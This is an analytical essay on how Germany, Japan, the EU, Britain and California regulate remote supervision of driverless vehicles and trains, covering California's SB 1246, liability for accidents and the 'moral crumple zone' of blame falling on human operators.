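An operator can't prove from its accident record that it meets the test until it has run trains for a long time. Suppose that trains with drivers have one fatal accident per 100 million km, and a new automated line runs 10 million km a year. If the line were as safe as the others, it would have a 37% chance of running for ten years without a fatal accident. If it were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 14%. The operator therefore has to show that the line is safe mainly by analysing what could fail, a step that the companies in Yokohama left out.

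The result also depends on which line the automated one is compared with. Almost any new automated line would do better than a Victorian line with open platforms. A fairer comparison is with a modern line that has the same doors and signalling but also has a driver.

### Germany, Japan, the European Union and Britain on the road

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required Level 4 driverless vehicles to have a **technical supervisor**, a named individual, not a company, who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres remotely. When a vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses it and decides whether to allow it. After the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and do whatever traffic safety requires. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

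German law also requires the vehicle to reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people and to stop safely instead. American companies describe the same protection in their letters to Senator Markey, but in Germany it is a condition of approval.

A German ordinance of 2022 required people doing the job to have a degree or an advanced technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. This requirement makes sense for someone who has to interpret fault reports, but much less for someone whose main task is to recognise a school bus in a camera picture.

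Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, under permits from the public safety commission of each prefecture. The operator must get someone to the scene after a crash, and must appoint a **supervisor of specified automated operation**, who either rides in the vehicle or works at a remote monitoring post. A remote supervisor has to check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated operation immediately if it isn't. A Waymo taxi, by contrast, can drive for hours without anyone looking at it.

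The European Union regulates the vehicle and leaves most decisions about staffing to its member states. Its 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems recognises a "remote intervention operator", who may help the vehicle but may not drive it. It also suggests a target for manufacturers of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each running 12 hours a day, would operate for about 13 million hours a year, so at that rate it would kill one or two people a year. A regulator would need several years of data to tell whether such a fleet was meeting the target. Approval of a vehicle does not by itself entitle anyone to run a service with it, because each country still decides what may use its roads.

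Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a results test much like the one for trains. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. The Act creates two kinds of responsible company. One answers for how the vehicle drives. The other, a licensed operator, oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and must detect and deal with problems. Later regulations will set out the operator's duties in detail. Under the timetable the government announced in June 2025, pilot passenger services could start from spring 2026, and the full system would follow in the second half of 2027.

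None of these four laws fixes a general number of vehicles per person. California came close to doing so.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's DMV finished its new regulations on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the regulations distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, and the DMV changed both definitions to match SAE International's after the industry objected to its first draft.

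The requirements for the two jobs differ greatly. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last public draft, gives the details. A remote driver needs:

- a permit from the DMV
- a licence for the type of vehicle, held for at least three years
- a nearly clean driving record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years
- training and certification for each type of remote driving task.

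The company must also assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce that risk. A remote assistant must have a valid driving licence and be certified for each type of request they answer. Both must obey police commands during a traffic stop. These rules began as conditions for testing vehicles, but the California DMV also applies them to commercial services.

The rules set no minimum number of assistants, but a company has to describe how it assigns requests and works out how many people it needs. The DMV can then question a plan that would fail in a power cut, if it examines the plan closely enough to notice the problem.

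The DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a foreign licence counts as "valid", so the rules allow Waymo to keep its agents in the Philippines.

The regulations also require each company to submit a safety case arguing that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. If the DMV finds a problem, it can now reduce the company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a person on board. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it did sparingly. When Cruise's cars caused a series of disruptions in August 2023, for example, the DMV had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

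### What survived of Senate Bill 1246

SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. The bill was originally much more prescriptive, but it had lost most of its staffing rules by then. The table compares the March version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), the May version in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

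| Provision | March 2026 | May 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers per passenger vehicle | At least one per three | At least one per five | No ratio |
| Must work in the United States | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | The same | Remote drivers only |
| Driving licence | Californian, for all three jobs | The same | Remote drivers only, and any licence valid for driving in California |
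| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum time set by the DMV | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Removing a car that blocks the road | 5 minutes if it can drive, otherwise 30 | The same | No general deadline |

The law no longer includes the one-to-three ratio or a fixed time for reaching the scene, and the licence rule now applies only to remote drivers. Anyone looking up the law should read the text itself, because GovBuddy's summary on the same page still lists the ratio.

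The bill no longer contained the ratio by the time of the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July. The committee noted that the bill still defined a type of vehicle that its rules no longer mentioned, apparently a leftover from earlier versions.

The location rule now has little effect on Waymo, the company that prompted it, because the law's binding section mentions only remote drivers and Waymo's overseas staff are remote assistants. The law's opening findings are broader, stating that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States for public safety. A company like Tesla, whose staff can steer a car from a distance, would have to comply if it offered such a service in California.

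Instead of the ratio, the law requires a company to have enough staff for remote workers to respond "immediately" whenever a vehicle or caller needs them. The company must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it expects. The only exception to the staffing requirement is a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control. A backlog like the one in San Francisco would therefore break the rule, unless the power cut had also taken down the mobile network.

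"Immediately" needs a definition, however. Even a well-staffed centre keeps a few requests waiting for a few seconds, and a company and a city could disagree about whether a ten-second wait counts as immediate. The penalties for slow remote answers are also weaker than those elsewhere in the law. A city can sue for up to $5,000 if a company fails to send a technician promptly, but slow remote answers fall under a different section, which the DMV enforces mainly by refusing to renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

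The closest thing to a deadline at the scene is a penalty of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. A car that blocks an ambulance for 25 minutes would not trigger this penalty, even if the delay endangered the patient. Missing one of the DMV's future guidelines carries no listed penalty of its own.

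Two other changes improved the bill. An early definition of a "fleetwide emergency" could have covered a fault in a few cars, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance worried that minor reports would swamp emergency dispatchers. The final text refers to a "substantial number" of vehicles. The same committee thought it arbitrary to accept only contractors with at least 50 technicians, since a small towing firm might be closer. The law also accepts towing firms that already work with the police or transport agencies.

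The enacted law leaves out a useful requirement from the May version, which would have made companies report every month how often remote staff exercised control over their vehicles. The state would have published the totals. The enacted law requires quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions and crashes, with published summaries for each manufacturer. It does not require companies to report how often remote assistants help or how often they are wrong, the figures that the companies refused to give Senator Markey.

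All of this takes effect on 1 July 2028.

### The argument over the bill

SEIU California, a large union, sponsored the bill, and supporters included associations of firefighters, highway patrol officers and police chiefs. They mainly argued that emergency crews were doing the companies' work. Conklin (2026), writing for an association of Californian cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, says the old law did not require companies to send anyone to a car that had crashed or was blocking a road. Senator Dave Cortese's office gives the example of a driverless car that got stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

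The union was also concerned about jobs. The law's findings mention displaced transport workers, and a ratio of one to three would have created many jobs. That concern may explain why the bill began with a number of workers instead of a response time, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

Opponents objected mainly to the fixed numbers. The industry pointed out that some California highways run for more than 60 miles between exits, so no technician could promise to arrive within ten minutes. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted legislators to see how the rule on answering emergency calls within 30 seconds worked before adding to it. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio treated driving a car and advising one as the same job and ignored how often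 vehicles request help.

The Reason Foundation is right about the ratio. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited Bogg and Birrell's experiment to support a ratio of one to five, but the experiment studied constant monitoring, so it can't show how many people a company needs to answer occasional requests.

The committee had its own doubts about the licence requirement. Only California residents can get a California licence, so the rule would have barred workers in the rest of the country, and the Supreme Court has been sceptical of residency requirements for jobs. The committee also saw little reason to require an American licence for assistants who never drive.

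The industry's advice to wait was weaker, since answering calls quickly does not move a car that needs towing. The enacted law is a reasonable compromise because it requires companies to send help but allows for roads that help cannot reach in ten minutes. Its value now depends largely on the DMV's guidelines.

### Federal law

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states license drivers and control traffic. Rules for remote staff can involve both, because licensing the staff looks like a state matter but regulating the controls they use is close to regulating vehicle design. The Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that existing federal law might take precedence over the bill's requirements for a manual override system. The final version mostly avoids this problem. It requires that, if a commercial vehicle has no steering wheel or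 pedals, remote staff be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in February 2026, is a bigger threat to California's law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, the bill would override all state and local laws on automated vehicles and allow some vehicles without manual controls. The committee considered its passage speculative. If Congress passed it in that form before July 2028, California's new duties might never take effect.

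Senator Markey, by contrast, has promised a bill that would set federal limits on how companies use remote staff. A national rule would make sense for this work, since an agent in Michigan may help cars in several states within an hour. But a promised bill has no legal force, and a federal law that removed state rules without replacing them would leave remote assistance with less oversight than it has now.

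### Who answers for an accident?

Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a school bus, a remote agent wrongly tells it to proceed, and the taxi hits a child. Several parties contributed, and each may be held responsible in a different way.

| Party | What it controlled | How it may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote worker | One answer | Retraining or dismissal, and a lawsuit or prosecution in serious cases |
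| Operator | Staffing, training, and where and when the taxis run | Compensation, penalties, loss of its permit |
| Manufacturer | When the software requests help and whether it obeys the answer | Claims for a defective product, recalls |
| Regulator | The permit and its conditions | Questions from legislators and official inquiries, but seldom damages |

The child's family most urgently needs to know who will pay, and lawmakers can settle that without first deciding who was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even without having made a mistake, and must have insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim of an accident caused by a self-driving vehicle, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

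The European Union's new product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including later updates, even without proof of negligence. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to show a defect, which is hard without the company's data, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

American victims mostly rely on state law. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a victim's family would sue the taxi company rather than an agent with modest savings. If the agent works for a contractor abroad, the taxi company and the contractor may argue about which of them pays.

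Waymo develops its driving system and operates its taxis, so it cannot easily blame somebody else. Responsibility is harder to assign when a city buys buses from one supplier, software from another and remote support from a third. A contract can prevent the kind of confusion that arose in Yokohama by naming the party responsible for each hazard before the service starts.

Punishment, unlike compensation, depends on what people knew and did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back. Britain's 2024 Act goes further by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information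 or provide false information about safety. Senior managers can also be liable.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control. Elish called this a **moral crumple zone**. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the confusing systems they were using.

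One argument is that automation spreads control across designers, managers and software, but people's ideas of responsibility change more slowly, so after an accident they still look for the person at the controls. On this view, that person is also the easiest to identify, and everyone else involved has a reason to let them take the blame.

The clearest example from driverless cars is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car failed to brake for a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

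Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that nearly always works, which people are known to do badly, and only that person was prosecuted. The driver was not entirely a scapegoat, since watching the road was the whole job. Something similar may have happened in Kuala Lumpur, where equipment failures left the train driver and the controllers to work out a train's direction in a tunnel, and investigators later faulted them.

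The remote agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin is a harder case. The agent had real control over that answer, and a careful person might well have got it right. But the agent did not write the ambiguous question, set the targets for speed or decide that one answer was enough to make a stopped car drive on.

Federal agencies and Senator Markey have questioned Waymo, and the agent remains anonymous, so the public consequences have not followed Elish's pattern. The pattern fits better inside the company. Withdrawing an agent's certification after a mistake is a sensible precaution, but it makes the agent a moral crumple zone if the company leaves the question unchanged.

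Waymo could find out which explanation is better by showing the same pictures and question to 100 other certified agents. If 30 of them also answered "No", replacing the original agent would fix almost nothing, and the fault would lie mainly with the design. If only one did, carelessness or poor training would be a more likely cause. An investigator could ask for this test before assigning blame.

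Remote drivers are more exposed to blame than remote assistants. They steer and brake, they are legally close to ordinary drivers, and in California they hold permits in their own names. Strict personal qualifications may keep unsuitable people out of the job, but they also make it easier to treat an accident as one person's failure. A remote driver who hits something when the video is delayed should therefore have access to the recording and the network data, which may be the only proof that the obstacle was not yet on the screen.

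Under Elish's argument, people who work with machines can still be at fault. An agent who answers without looking at the picture deserves blame, even if the company designed the system badly. But blaming the agent should not reduce what the company owes, because the company chose how much would depend on a single answer.
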